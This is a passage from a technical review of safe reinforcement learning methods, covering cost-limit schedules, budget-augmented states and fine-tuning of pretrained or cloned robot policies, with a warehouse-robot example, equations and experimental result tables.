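Below the limit, $g$ is negative, so it acts as a small bonus for staying safe. The bonus levels off at $\alpha$, which keeps the agent from becoming so cautious that it never reaches its goal.

The slope of $g$ determines how strongly it discourages additional cost. Above the limit, the slope is 1. With $\alpha=0.5$ and cost measured in unsafe steps per episode, it is 0.14 one step below the limit and 0.02 two steps below. At the warehouse controller's margin of 20 steps, it is practically zero, so the penalty would do almost nothing to stop the robot from using up most of that margin.

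The robot should still stop slightly below the limit. Suppose the penalty factor is ten times the reward that the robot gains from one more unsafe step. The robot then stops gaining when the slope is 0.1, which for $\alpha=0.5$ is about 1.2 steps below the limit. Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that the penalised problem has the same solution as the original one if the factor is large enough. That can't hold exactly if the original solution lies on the limit, because the bonus still rewards moving slightly below it.

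In their experiments on two simulated running robots, setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 earned more reward but led to frequent violations, while 0.5 gave the best compliance at a reasonable reward. Raising $\alpha$ above 0.5 made little difference. In Safety Gymnasium, a newer version of Safety Gym, they used 0.1, and the learned policies often broke the limit.

SMPO's weight has a similar shape, nearly flat until the cost nears the limit and steep beyond it. SMPO moves the steep part during training, whereas IP3O keeps it fixed. No one has compared the two methods directly, so it is unclear whether a smoother penalty can replace a relaxed start.

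### A cloned start with a tightening limit

No published experiment appears to clone a cautious controller and then tighten a cost limit. The SMPO, CLiC and IP3O experiments start from untrained networks. SIM imitates episodes from a policy it has trained from scratch. Hoang and colleagues state that SIM can work from any starting policy or set of trajectories, which would include a controller's records, but they did not test it with a controller.

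A few studies come close:

- Ota, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Trajectory Optimization for Unknown Constrained Systems using Reinforcement Learning*, guide a robot arm with a path from a motion planner. The arm first learns in simulation without a collision penalty, which then rises gradually. Because the changing penalty gives the critic a moving target, a cloning loss keeps the policy near its own best collision-free episodes. The policy does not start as a clone.
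- Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022) train a baseline without constraints. A second policy clones it early in training while constrained reinforcement learning makes that policy safer. The baseline can take any form, but here it is a reckless one.
- Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026), in *SafeMPO*, move the policy toward the safe set in small steps. Each update first finds a safer solution and then clones it into the network, so the policy copies an improved version of itself instead of a controller.
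- *CRAX* (2026), a set of safe learning benchmarks, tests a warm start from an unconstrained policy. The agent trains without a limit for half of its steps and under the limit for the rest. This helped on only one of the four tasks reported, a walking task on which direct training had produced overly cautious policies.

There is less reason to relax the limit when the policy starts as a clone of a competent controller. The clone can already do the task, so it is unlikely to get stuck at the starting point. Its cost critic can learn from the controller's records before reinforcement learning begins. However, a cautious controller's records contain few unsafe steps, so the critic may still be wrong about dangerous actions. A relaxed limit might still help the clone find a faster route that is unsafe on the first few attempts.

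Starting with a relaxed limit could add considerable cost during training. Suppose the warehouse robot's clone has an expected cost of 5 and trains on SMPO's schedule, with a starting limit of 50. Its initial margin is then 45, compared with 20 under a fixed limit of 25. If learning raises its cost by 1 per epoch, it passes the final limit of 25 at epoch 20 and meets the falling limit at epoch 30, when both are 35. It then follows the limit down to 25 at epoch 50. Even with perfect enforcement, the robot would incur about 4,500 units of cost above the final limit, all of which a fixed limit of 25 would have prevented.

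A poor clone with an expected cost of 65, for example, breaks the final limit from the first episode. Lowering the limit gradually from 65 may then cause fewer violations than enforcing the final limit immediately. The ADRC formula adjusts to both good and poor clones because it starts from the policy's own cost. For a clone with an expected cost of 5, the limit rises to about 10 at time 10, 17 at time 20 and 24 at time 50.

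## Starting with a strict cost limit and loosening it

A schedule can also start below the final cost limit and rise towards it. Simmer, the method in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, does this to reduce constraint violations during training. SMPO and CLiC instead relax the limit early so that the agent learns the task better.

The researchers start with a strict limit because, in their experiments, lower limits usually led to smaller bursts of cost during training. They suggest that under a strict limit the policy quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe, but they offer no proof.

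### The remaining cost allowance

Simmer adds one number to the state, the cost that the agent may still incur in the current episode. The idea comes from an earlier paper by the same group. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, wanted constraints that hold in every episode and not just on average, because a plane that lands safely 99% of the time is not safe enough. If $c_t$ is the cost of step $t$ and $\gamma$ is the discount factor for cost, the allowance $z_t$ follows

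$$z_0=d,\qquad z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma}.$$

The episode meets the limit if the allowance never falls below zero. Costs can't be negative, so an overspent allowance stays overspent.

Suppose the warehouse robot starts an episode with a limit of 10 and takes two unsafe steps early on:

| Step | Cost | Allowance after the step, $\gamma=1$ | Allowance after the step, $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
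| Start | – | 10 | 10.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 10.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 9.19 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 | 8.28 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 8.36 |

With discounting, the allowance grows on safe steps because later costs count for less. At $\gamma=0.995$, an allowance of 10 would grow to about 1,500 after 1,000 steps if no costs are incurred. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, found that a discounted allowance worked much worse than an undiscounted one. They suggest that the wide range of values makes early learning too hard, and also point out that benchmarks count undiscounted cost.

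### Whether a policy needs the allowance

The Simmer paper uses two safe paths that cross to show why the robot needs to know its remaining allowance. Suppose the warehouse robot can take one short cut with a cost of 8 before a junction and another with a cost of 8 after it. Either fits within a limit of 10, but together they cost 16. The robot's position at the junction is the same whether or not it took the first short cut, but its remaining allowance is 2 if it did and 10 if it didn't.

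The paper concludes that the best policy must depend on the allowance, which is true when the constraint applies to every episode. When it applies to average cost, however, standard theory says there is always an optimal policy that uses only the ordinary state, as Moghimi and Ávila Pires note. For example, if half of all episodes begin with the first short cut, the robot could take the second one on three-quarters of its visits to the junction. The average cost would be exactly 10, although 37.5% of episodes would cost 16.

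The allowance might still make an average constraint easier to learn. When unsafe steps are rare, an ordinary agent can detect a violation only after the episode, while an agent with the allowance can predict it. Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested this by training versions of their algorithm with and without the allowance. The table shows the finished policies' results on a task where a car robot drives to goals under a cost limit of 25.

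| Version | Return | Average cost | Episodes over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average constraint, no allowance | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% |
| Average constraint, with allowance | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Penalty on excess cost, with allowance | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |

Adding the allowance alone changed little at this limit, though it helped at a limit of zero. The large improvement in safety came from penalising only the cost above the limit in each episode, which prevents low-cost episodes from offsetting high-cost ones.

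### Two schedulers

Simmer trains the policy for one epoch at a time under a working limit $d_k$, then chooses the next limit. Ideally, the scheduler would minimise the total amount by which cost exceeds the final limit during training. This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so the paper proposes two heuristics.

PI Simmer uses a proportional-integral controller, which responds to the current error and to the sum of recent errors. The designer supplies a rising sequence of reference limits $d_k^{\text{ref}}$. If $C_k$ is the cost observed in epoch $k$, the error is $e_k=d_k^{\text{ref}}-C_k$ and the next limit is

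$$d_{k+1}=d_k+\text{clip}\Big(K_p\,e_k+K_i\sum_i e_i,\;-\Delta,\;\Delta\Big),$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest change allowed in one epoch. The full version also smooths the error and corrects for the build-up that occurs when $\Delta$ cuts a change short.

In the pendulum experiment described below, $K_p$ was 0.01 and $K_i$ was 0.005. Suppose the reference is 10 and the cost has been 5 for ten epochs. The errors add up to 50, so the limit rises by $0.05+0.25=0.3$. If the cost then jumps to 18 and stays there, the error becomes −8, but the limit keeps rising for four more epochs because the sum still includes the large positive errors from the earlier safe epochs. Small gains also worked better in the paper's tests, where a large $K_i$ changed the limit abruptly and later left the controller unable to react to violations.

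Q Simmer replaces the controller with a small reinforcement learning agent. Its states are the possible limits, such as 10, 15, 20 and 25, and its actions move the limit down one place, leave it alone or move it up one place. The reward depends on how the observed cost compares with the current limit:

| Observed cost | Down | Stay | Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well above the limit | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Close to the limit | −1 | 1 | 1 |
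| Well below the limit | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The agent estimates the value $Q(s,a)$ of each action $a$ at each limit $s$ and updates it after every epoch:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\ell)\,Q(s,a)+\ell\,\big(r+\max_b Q(s',b)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the new limit and $\ell$ is the learning rate. It usually picks the action with the highest value, but in the pendulum experiment it chose at random 5% of the time. Its state doesn't include the latest cost, so a single violation need not change its choice. It has to learn from repeated violations that a limit has become unsafe. In exchange, the designer needs to supply only the list of possible limits and not the times at which to switch between them.

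### Pendulum and Safety Gym results

The agent has to swing a pendulum up to vertical. A region on one side incurs cost, so the agent should learn to swing up from the other side. The paper tested both schedulers on this task with a constraint on every episode, and compared them with PPO using the allowance and a fixed limit. Both schedulers substantially reduced the number of episodes that broke the constraint. PI Simmer, which had the benefit of a schedule chosen in advance, did better than Q Simmer. Both still had a burst of violations at the start.

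With a constraint on average cost, the schedulers were unnecessary. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had trouble converging on the pendulum, but adding the allowance to its state nearly eliminated violations of the average limit. Gradually raising the limit reduced violations further, though not by much at the highest limit tested. The allowance also made training more stable in a navigation task with a large hazard in front of the goal. These results come from three runs per method, with untuned settings for the pendulum, which may explain why the allowance helped more than it did for Moghimi and Ávila Pires.

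The Safety Gym experiments raised the limit from 10 to 25 in increments of 5, with 200 epochs, or about 10.6 million steps, between changes. They used neither scheduler. The main comparison was between Simmer and the PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues, which had a fixed limit of 25. Both earned far more reward than CPO and the ordinary Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO. The table gives averages over five runs, with Simmer first in each pair.

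| Task | Final return | Final cost | Unsafe steps per 1,000 in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 25.2 / 26.2 | 24.6 / 25.6 | 17.7 / 25.1 |
| Point robot, button | 10.4 / 10.5 | 24.4 / 24.0 | 18.3 / 25.6 |
| Point robot, push | 10.3 / 10.5 | 25.9 / 23.6 | 17.7 / 22.8 |
| Car robot, goal | 24.0 / 27.5 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 17.8 / 25.5 |
| Car robot, button | 1.9 / 1.1 | 26.0 / 25.0 | 18.1 / 25.5 |
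| Car robot, push | 8.0 / 6.7 | 17.6 / 19.4 | 14.4 / 20.1 |

Simmer cut unsafe steps during training by 22% to 30%. But if each of the four limits applies for the same length of time, a policy that stayed exactly at its current limit would average 17.5 unsafe steps per 1,000. The lower limits therefore account for almost all of the reduction. A fixed limit of 17.5 might have done equally well on this measure, but the experiments don't include one. The cost rate counts every unsafe step, so it doesn't show how often either method exceeded the final limit.

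Simmer's finished policies were no safer than the PID method's. Their final cost was lower on only two of the six tasks, and it was slightly above 25 on three. Starting with a strict limit reduced the cost incurred during training, but by the end the policies were using almost all of the extra cost that the looser limit allowed, except on the car's pushing task. The strict start also slowed learning, because the agent in effect learns a series of safe policies, and it lowered the return on the car's goal task by 13%.

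### Later tests of budget schedules

Few later experiments start with a strict cost limit. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark for agents that learn from images, describes research on combining curricula with safe reinforcement learning as sparse. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* tests a schedule that tightens the limit, because the schedule was designed for policies whose costs start above the final limit.

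*Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) chooses each cost budget according to the agent's current performance. It can start with a looser budget than the deployment budget because an agent that always fails under the deployment budget gets no useful learning signal. If the agent already performs well enough under the deployment budget, the rule selects that budget immediately, so a competent clone would skip the relaxed period.

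Moghimi and Ávila Pires draw a random cost limit between 0 and 30 for each training episode instead of following a schedule. The policy learns to act under any limit in that range, so an operator can choose the limit after training. On the car's goal task with a limit of 25, this raised the return of their excess-cost version from 30.1 to 33.3, but it also raised the share of episodes over the limit from 0.7% to 9.4%. They measured only finished policies, so it is unclear whether random limits make training safer than rising ones.

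Other recent work uses the remaining budget to decide which actions are acceptable. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) works out in advance which states are safe for each remaining budget and rules out unsafe actions before the agent acts. *RBGA* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to robot hands that learn with help from a policy pretrained on recorded data. Early in an episode, the pretrained policy acts if its predicted future cost fits the remaining budget and isn't much higher than the learner's. For example, if 15 of a budget of 25 has been used, 10 remains. A pretrained policy's action with a predicted cost of 12 doesn't fit, so the learner acts instead if its own predicted cost is 10 or less. If neither action fits, the robot takes the one with the lower predicted cost. The learner itself starts untrained, so this is not a warm start.

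### Which direction suits a warm start

Simmer's policies also start untrained, and no published experiment appears to clone a cautious controller and then gradually raise the cost limit. The case for doing this is therefore based on reasoning, which the warehouse robot can illustrate.

The clone's expected cost of 5 is already below Simmer's first limit of 10, so the strict limit hinders it little at first. Unlike an untrained policy, the clone doesn't have to become safer before it can do the task. The Simmer paper describes the initial burst of violations as unavoidable without further assumptions. Starting from a clone with a measured cost of 5 is such an assumption, so much of that burst may never occur.

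The strict limit becomes useful when the robot starts to improve. If the multiplier's delay lets cost overshoot a fixed limit of 25 by 10, cost peaks at 35. If the limit instead starts at 10 and then rises to 15, the same overshoot produces peaks of 20 and 25, neither of which exceeds the final limit of 25. Later stages could still produce violations, but by then the multiplier is already positive and the cost critic has been trained on some moderately unsafe behaviour, which is mostly missing from the cautious controller's records.

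A starting limit of 50, as on SMPO's schedule, would instead let the robot exceed its margin. Raising the limit from 10 to 25 in four equal stages would permit 26,250 units of cost over the 1,500 episodes of SMPO's relaxed period, less than half of what SMPO's schedule permits.

Raising the limit in stages also lets the operator stop early. If going from 15 to 20 barely speeds up deliveries, the operator can stay at 15 and keep a margin of 10. But a schedule that always continues to 25 only delays the loss of the controller's margin, as Simmer's final costs suggest.

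Both of Simmer's schedulers would need changes for this purpose, because they raise the limit whenever cost is low. PI Simmer treats unused margin as an error to correct. With a reference of 10, the pendulum gains and no cap on changes, a clone that stayed at a cost of 5 would see its limit rise from 10 to 25 in about 33 epochs. Q Simmer would also receive its highest reward for raising the limit. But the clone's cost is low because it copied a cautious controller, so the low cost doesn't show that it can explore safely under a looser limit. A better rule might loosen the limit only after reward has levelled off, which is also when CLiC's dynamic schedule tightens it.

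The argument also depends on how accurately the clone copies the baseline controller. If copying errors have raised the clone's cost to 9, exploration noise could push it over a limit of 10 almost immediately. The designer should therefore measure the clone's cost first and set the initial limit slightly above it. This works only if the clone's cost is below the final limit.

### The risk of staying near the controller

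The main objection to a strict limit is that it may keep the policy too close to the controller. Suppose a faster route through the warehouse has an expected cost of 18 while the robot is learning it and 8 once the robot drives it well. The learned behaviour would meet a limit of 10, but the multiplier penalises the attempts needed to learn it. The robot may stop trying the route and end up only driving slightly faster along the old one. Zhang and Guo relax the limit early partly to prevent this, and warm-started policies can explore too cautiously even without a strict limit.

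Several experiments show that strict limits can hold back learning. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) found that the agent barely improved under very low cost thresholds, while higher ones caused violations to rise steeply. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026), a limit of 20 on every task reduced returns to near zero on pushing and button tasks for all the methods compared, but PPO with a Lagrange multiplier still earned a return of 23.5 on the goal task. A starting limit that works for one task may therefore be too strict for another.

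Agents trained with a separate implementation of Simmer were similarly timid. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a set of benchmark results from a software library, reports negative returns for both of its Simmer versions on all four button tasks. On one task, the TRPO version finished with a return of −1.4 and a cost of only 2, far below the limit of 25. TRPO with a PID-controlled multiplier achieved a return of 6.4 there but exceeded the limit, with a cost of 28. Training lasted 10 million steps, fewer than the original Simmer experiments used for their first limit alone, so the agents may have needed more training.

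These agents all had to learn their tasks under the limit, whereas a clone can already do its task. Simmer assumes that the task is solvable at every limit on the schedule, and the warehouse controller shows that this is true for any limit of 5 or more. Too strict a limit will therefore probably slow a good clone's improvement rather than make it fail completely. Raising the limit later may let the policy switch to the faster route, but only if it still explores enough to try it.

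Two recent methods try to expand beyond behaviour already known to be safe without loosening the limit on real equipment. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) argues that a search confined to known safe policies can miss the best one. Its agent tries riskier behaviour in a learned model of the environment and uses what it learns to enlarge the set of policies it can safely run. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a policy on recorded data and then adjusts only the policy's target return. With a cost limit of 20, it was the only method in its comparison to satisfy the constraint on every task. It generally stayed safe while searching for a better target, but in some cases safety was harder to maintain after the first deployment.

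## Fine-tuning a pretrained safe policy directly

Most experiments with moving cost limits started from untrained policies. In *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024) instead started from pretrained policies, most of which already met the cost limit, and continued training them with a Lagrange multiplier. This often worked badly, so they developed a method called Marvel to fix it.

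Their policies come from offline safe reinforcement learning, which trains a policy, a reward critic and a cost critic on a fixed set of recorded experience. Unlike cloning, it uses the recorded rewards and costs, so the policy can avoid the worst behaviour in the data instead of copying all of it. The later online training, in the simulator, used SAC with a multiplier.

### Results at a cost limit of 20

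The table covers six tasks in which simulated balls, cars and walking robots move forward or around a circle. Each entry gives reward and then cost, averaged over five runs. The arrows go from the values at the first checkpoint, a fifth of the way through training, to those at the end.

| Task | Pretrained policy | Warm start | From scratch | Marvel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallCircle | 166 / 11 | 55 / 0.0 → 177 / 18.5 | 171 / 88.9 → 242 / 10.9 | 580 / 19.2 → 604 / 19.8 |
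| BallRun | 262 / 3 | 346 / 22.1 → 132 / 23.0 | 1,056 / 75.4 → 315 / 5.6 | 276 / 5.8 → 307 / 5.5 |
| CarCircle | 265 / 14 | 73 / 71.1 → 142 / 24.1 | 49 / 16.4 → 115 / 12.7 | 331 / 18.8 → 341 / 19.5 |
| CarRun | 544 / 72 | 384 / 64.4 → 391 / 16.9 | 337 / 74.3 → 294 / 7.2 | 538 / 17.0 → 548 / 18.2 |
| AntCircle | 4.0 / 39 | 1.1 / 0.0 → 1.3 / 0.0 | 1.2 / 0.0 → 1.5 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 0.0 → 5.6 / 0.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 113 / 17 | 1,696 / 180.5 → 974 / 15.4 | 39 / 0.0 → 1,074 / 28.8 | 1,344 / 19.2 → 1,545 / 20.0 |

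The plain warm start failed in two opposite ways. In BallCircle the policy became too conservative. Its reward fell from 166 to 55 while its cost fell to zero, leaving the full margin of 20 unused. In CarCircle and HalfCheetah the policy exceeded the cost limit. Cost rose from 14 to 71 in CarCircle and from 17 to 181 in HalfCheetah, which turned margins of 6 and 3 into −51 and −161. Reward rose in HalfCheetah but fell by almost three-quarters in CarCircle.

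By the end of training, the warm-started policies in BallRun and CarCircle had lower reward and higher cost than before fine-tuning. Training from scratch met the limit on five of the six tasks, while the warm start met it on four.

Marvel finished within the limit on all six tasks, but it used up most of the pretrained policy's margin where that margin was small. The margin fell from 9 to 0.2 in BallCircle, from 6 to 0.5 in CarCircle and from 3 to zero in HalfCheetah. In BallRun it fell only from 17 to 14.5. The two policies that started over the limit ended under it.

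Chen and colleagues give conflicting accounts of whether the plain warm start used Marvel's multiplier control. The discrepancy probably matters little, because in a separate experiment that control made hardly any difference unless they also corrected the critics.

### Critics that rank actions wrongly

A policy trained offline can't test actions, so many offline methods penalise those missing from the data. CPQ, which produced the pretrained policies in the table, generates such actions and raises their predicted cost. Most recorded steps have zero cost, so the cost critic learns to predict low cost for familiar actions and high cost for unfamiliar ones, regardless of how safe they are. When online training begins, the policy avoids unfamiliar actions, including ones that would earn more reward at little cost. This explains its overly cautious behaviour in BallCircle.

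Policy updates depend more on how a critic ranks actions than on the exact values it predicts. Chen and colleagues therefore measured Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted values and the values they observed in simulation. For $n$ state-action pairs whose two ranks differ by $d_i$, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For four actions, $\rho$ is −1 if a critic ranks them in the reverse of their true order and 0.8 if it only swaps two neighbours. The table gives the correlations before and after Marvel's correction, for state-action pairs from the recorded data and for random ones.

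| Critic and task | Recorded pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, BallCircle | −0.39 → 0.83 | −0.24 → 0.57 |
| Cost, BallCircle | 0.17 → 0.83 | −0.25 → 0.36 |
| Reward, CarRun | −0.51 → 0.83 | −0.11 → −0.01 |
| Cost, CarRun | −0.43 → 0.49 | −0.24 → 0.13 |

Before the correction, seven of the eight correlations were negative. In CarRun, even on recorded pairs, the critics tended to assign lower values to better actions and higher costs to safer ones. A policy that follows such critics tends to get worse in both reward and safety.

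The correction worked much better on recorded state-action pairs than on random ones. In CarRun, the corrected reward critic still ranked random pairs no better than chance, and the cost critic did only slightly better. The correction is therefore weakest on the unfamiliar states and actions that the agent reaches during exploration, where the risk is greatest.

Chen and colleagues report no correlations for CarCircle or HalfCheetah, where the warm start lost its margin. A cost critic that ranks actions wrongly could also explain those failures, but so could a multiplier that starts too low.

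### A multiplier that does not transfer

Some offline methods also train a Lagrange multiplier, but it can be far too large to carry over to online training with the policy. In BallCircle, the offline method BEAR-lag ended with a multiplier of about 1,500, while online training needed only about 0.65. At 1,500, avoiding one unit of cost is worth about two and a half times the reward the best policy earns in a whole episode.

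The ordinary update would correct such a value slowly. Suppose the warehouse robot inherits a multiplier of 1,500 and needs 0.65. With a learning rate of 0.01, an expected cost of 5 and a limit of 25, the multiplier falls by 0.2 per update, so it would take about 7,500 updates to come down. Until then, the robot would have little reason to try anything risky.

Starting the multiplier at zero causes the opposite problem. Chen and colleagues compared starting at zero with starting at a well-chosen value, 0.65 in BallCircle and 0.5 in CarRun, using corrected critics for both. The well-chosen value kept cost under control, while starting at zero led to large violations and slower learning. But the team found the good values by trial and error, and no theory predicts them. With uncorrected critics, a well-chosen value improved on the plain warm start but still fell well short of Marvel.

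### Correcting the critics before fine-tuning

Marvel's first step, value pre-alignment, takes place before any online training. It freezes the pretrained policy $\pi_0$ and retrains both critics on the recorded data, without the penalties for unfamiliar actions. For a recorded step from state $s$ to $s'$ with action $a$ and reward $r$, the reward critic $Q$ minimises the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and

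$$r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_0}\big[\hat Q(s',a')-\alpha\log\pi_0(a'\mid s')\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\hat Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. The cost critic uses the same formula with cost in place of reward. The term with $\alpha$ raises the predictions where the policy is uncertain what to do. Chen and colleagues gave it twice as much weight for reward as for cost, so that the policy would explore but still have fairly accurate cost estimates.

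They also bound the remaining error. After $K$ rounds it is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa\,\epsilon}}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^K\times(\text{initial error}),$$

where $\epsilon$ measures how well the network can fit the data, and $\kappa$ is the most by which the policy's visits to any state-action pair can exceed their share of the data. With $\gamma=0.99$, the second term halves about every 69 rounds. The first term doesn't shrink with more rounds, and it multiplies the fitting error by 100. The bound also averages over what the pretrained policy does, so it says little about actions that the policy has yet to try.

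In practice, the corrected critics tend to overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions. Chen and colleagues consider this useful early in fine-tuning because it encourages exploration. Luo, Xie and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion on the same problem without safety costs, in *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL*. When they only re-evaluated the critic in this way, performance fell sharply at the start of fine-tuning and never recovered.

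Luo and colleagues trust the policy over the critic. They keep the critic's value for the policy's preferred action and lower any other value that exceeds it. If the warehouse robot prefers to pass a doorway at 0.6 metres per second, with a value of 10, and the critic gives an untried speed of 0.9 a value of 14, the method lowers the 14 to below 10. The less likely the policy is to choose an action, the lower its value ends up. This made fine-tuning stable. Capping these values looks like the safer choice for a clone of a cautious controller, though it probably slows improvement, and they didn't test it under a cost limit.

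### Adjusting the multiplier faster

Marvel doesn't try to find the right initial multiplier. It uses a PID controller like that of Stooke and colleagues, so the multiplier responds to the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and any recent rise in cost. The new part is that the strength of each response, its gain, changes during training. If $\bar c$ is the recent average cost and $d$ the limit, the gain on the current excess becomes

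$$K_p\leftarrow K_p\Big(1+0.05\,\frac{\bar c-d}{\bar c}\Big),$$

and the gain on the accumulated excess follows the same rule. Both grow while cost is over the limit and shrink while it is under. The gain on rising cost can only grow, and it grows faster when cost fluctuates more. No gain can go below a tenth of its initial value or above ten times that value.

This rule suits a policy that starts near the limit better than one that starts far below it. The warehouse clone's expected cost is 5 and its limit is 25, so the bracket equals 0.8 and both gains reach their minimum after 11 updates. If average cost then jumps to 50, the gains grow by only 2.5% per update and need 94 updates to return to their initial values. The response to rising cost would still work, but the other two responses would be weakest when the robot left its safe range. A designer could avoid this by holding the gains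 constant until cost first nears the limit.

### Ablations and the remaining cost spike

Both parts of Marvel were necessary. With corrected critics but the ordinary multiplier update, cost took much longer to fall. With a fixed-gain PID controller, average cost was close to the limit, but the cost at a given moment often went well over it.

Chen and colleagues also varied the critic correction in BallCircle, always with Marvel's multiplier control:

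| Critic correction | Final reward | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both critics, with the uncertainty term | 604 | 19.8 |
| Both critics, without it | 511 | 16.9 |
| Reward critic only, without it | 365 | 11.2 |
| Cost critic only, without it | 64 | 5.3 |
| Both, with it, but retrained from random weights | 1 | 51.0 |

Correcting only the cost critic left the policy about as conservative as the plain warm start was at its first checkpoint. Correcting only the reward critic worked much better here, but it made training unstable on several tasks and pushed cost far over the limit in CarRun. The last row shows that the pretrained critics contained useful information even though they ranked actions badly.

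Starting from a better pretrained policy didn't preserve more of the margin. In another BallCircle experiment, the pretrained policy had a reward of 446 and a cost of 6, which was 14 below the limit. Marvel raised the reward to 605, almost the same as for the weaker policy, and the cost to 20.9, which was 0.9 over the limit. Chen and colleagues call the violation minor, and it is, but fine-tuning still used up the whole margin.

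Chen and colleagues acknowledge that cost can spike when fine-tuning begins, because the corrected critics encourage exploration before the multiplier has adjusted. In the clearest case, CarRun with a policy pretrained by BEAR-lag, cost rose from 17 to 60 by the first checkpoint, then fell to 19.2. With the plain warm start, cost was 38 at that checkpoint but ended at 50.

Chen and colleagues plot the best reward so far against the total cost of training, and Marvel earned the most reward for a given cost. This comparison is a fair measure of efficiency, but it doesn't show how many episodes exceeded the limit. On AntRun, another of the ten tasks, Marvel barely improved either reward or cost.

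### What carries over to clones

Behavioural cloning produces only a policy, so no badly scaled multiplier or critic with a built-in penalty on unfamiliar actions carries over into fine-tuning. The designer still has to choose an initial multiplier and train critics, and the controller's records are the obvious data to use.

Those records contain so few unsafe steps that a cost critic could learn to predict almost no cost anywhere. Without a penalty on unfamiliar actions, nothing would raise those predictions for a dangerous speed that the controller never used. A clone is therefore probably more likely to lose its safety margin than to become overly cautious.

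In their one cloning experiment, Chen and colleagues cloned the behaviour in their recorded data, trained critics to evaluate the clone and used those critics to start fine-tuning. Cost stayed above the limit, even with Marvel's multiplier control. They attribute this to unsafe actions in the data, which came from a mixture of policies of varying quality. A cautious controller's records contain far fewer such actions, so a clone of one may not fail in the same way, but the result does show that a fast-reacting multiplier can't always compensate for a poor starting point.

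*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends that fine-tuning preserve the pretrained policy if it performs better than the recorded data, and keep using the data if the data performs better. A clone with copying errors usually performs worse than the controller that produced its data. By this rule, a designer should keep training on the controller's records instead of penalising distance from the clone, which would also preserve the clone's mistakes.

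Some methods avoid fine-tuning the pretrained weights. *FOSP* (2024) freezes the pretrained policy, transfers its critics to a new policy and switches between the two. Yu and colleagues found that direct fine-tuning earned less reward than their own method, which also freezes the pretrained policy, on four robot-hand tasks with a cost limit of 30.

### A safety multiplier that never falls

Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, try to stop the cycle in which an ordinary multiplier falls once the policy is safe and then lets cost rise again. Their safety-guiding policy constraint adds a second multiplier that can rise but never fall. During each policy update, the algorithm takes the policy's action $a$ in a stored state $s$ and tries small random changes to it. It picks the change $\Delta a$ that minimises

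$$w\,\lVert\Delta a\rVert_1+\max\big(0,\;Q_C(s,a+\Delta a)-d\big),$$

where $Q_C$ is the cost critic's prediction, $d$ is the limit and $w$ is the penalty on large changes. If some change lowers the predicted violation by enough, the update pulls the policy toward the changed action, and the second multiplier grows. If the action already looks safe, the best change is zero and the multiplier keeps its value. The next time the policy leaves the safe region, the pull returns at full strength.

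On three navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, the final policies trained with the new constraint had average costs of 12.6, 13.0 and 14.4, compared with 21.3, 25.9 and 26.9 for SAC with an ordinary multiplier. The new constraint kept costs about 11 to 12 below the limit, a larger margin than most other methods leave. Reward rose on the first task and fell by 9% and 10% on the other two. One likely reason for the larger margins is that the method checks predicted cost separately for each sampled state, so safe states can't offset dangerous ones.

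All of these policies started untrained, so the experiments don't show what would happen after a warm start. If the second multiplier started at zero, it would give a clone no protection until the critic first predicted a violation. The method also relies on the cost critic to rank actions by safety. Liu and colleagues correct the critic's average error with a single number, which can't fix a wrong ranking. With a cost critic like the uncorrected one in CarRun, the method could push the policy toward more dangerous actions. A designer would need to correct the critic first, as Marvel does.

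### Forgetting safe behaviour

Fine-tuning can also erase behaviour in states that the agent has stopped visiting. The policy uses the same network parameters in every state, so an update that improves the warehouse robot's driving in one aisle can change how it drives in another. If the robot no longer uses the second aisle, its new experience won't correct the change.

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał et al., 2024) describes two ways this happens. A pretrained policy may know only the later part of a task and forget it while learning the earlier part. Or it may be an imperfect clone whose mistakes keep it from reaching the later part, so its skills there decay. The paper's example of the second is a clone of a rule-based program that plays NetHack, a dungeon game. The clone scored about 5,000 points but rarely left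 the first level. Plain fine-tuning made it worse, while fine-tuning with a penalty for departing from the clone's policy raised its score to over 10,000.

The best penalty depended on the problem. In NetHack, it was one that kept the policy close to the clone in the states the policy was currently visiting. That penalty failed in a four-stage robot task where the pretrained policy knew only the last two stages. Wołczyk and colleagues instead had the robot keep imitating the pretrained policy in stored states from those two stages, and it then completed all four stages 80% of the time. The recipe's imitation term offers the same protection, because it covers recorded states whether or not the robot still visits them, but fading out the term removes that protection.

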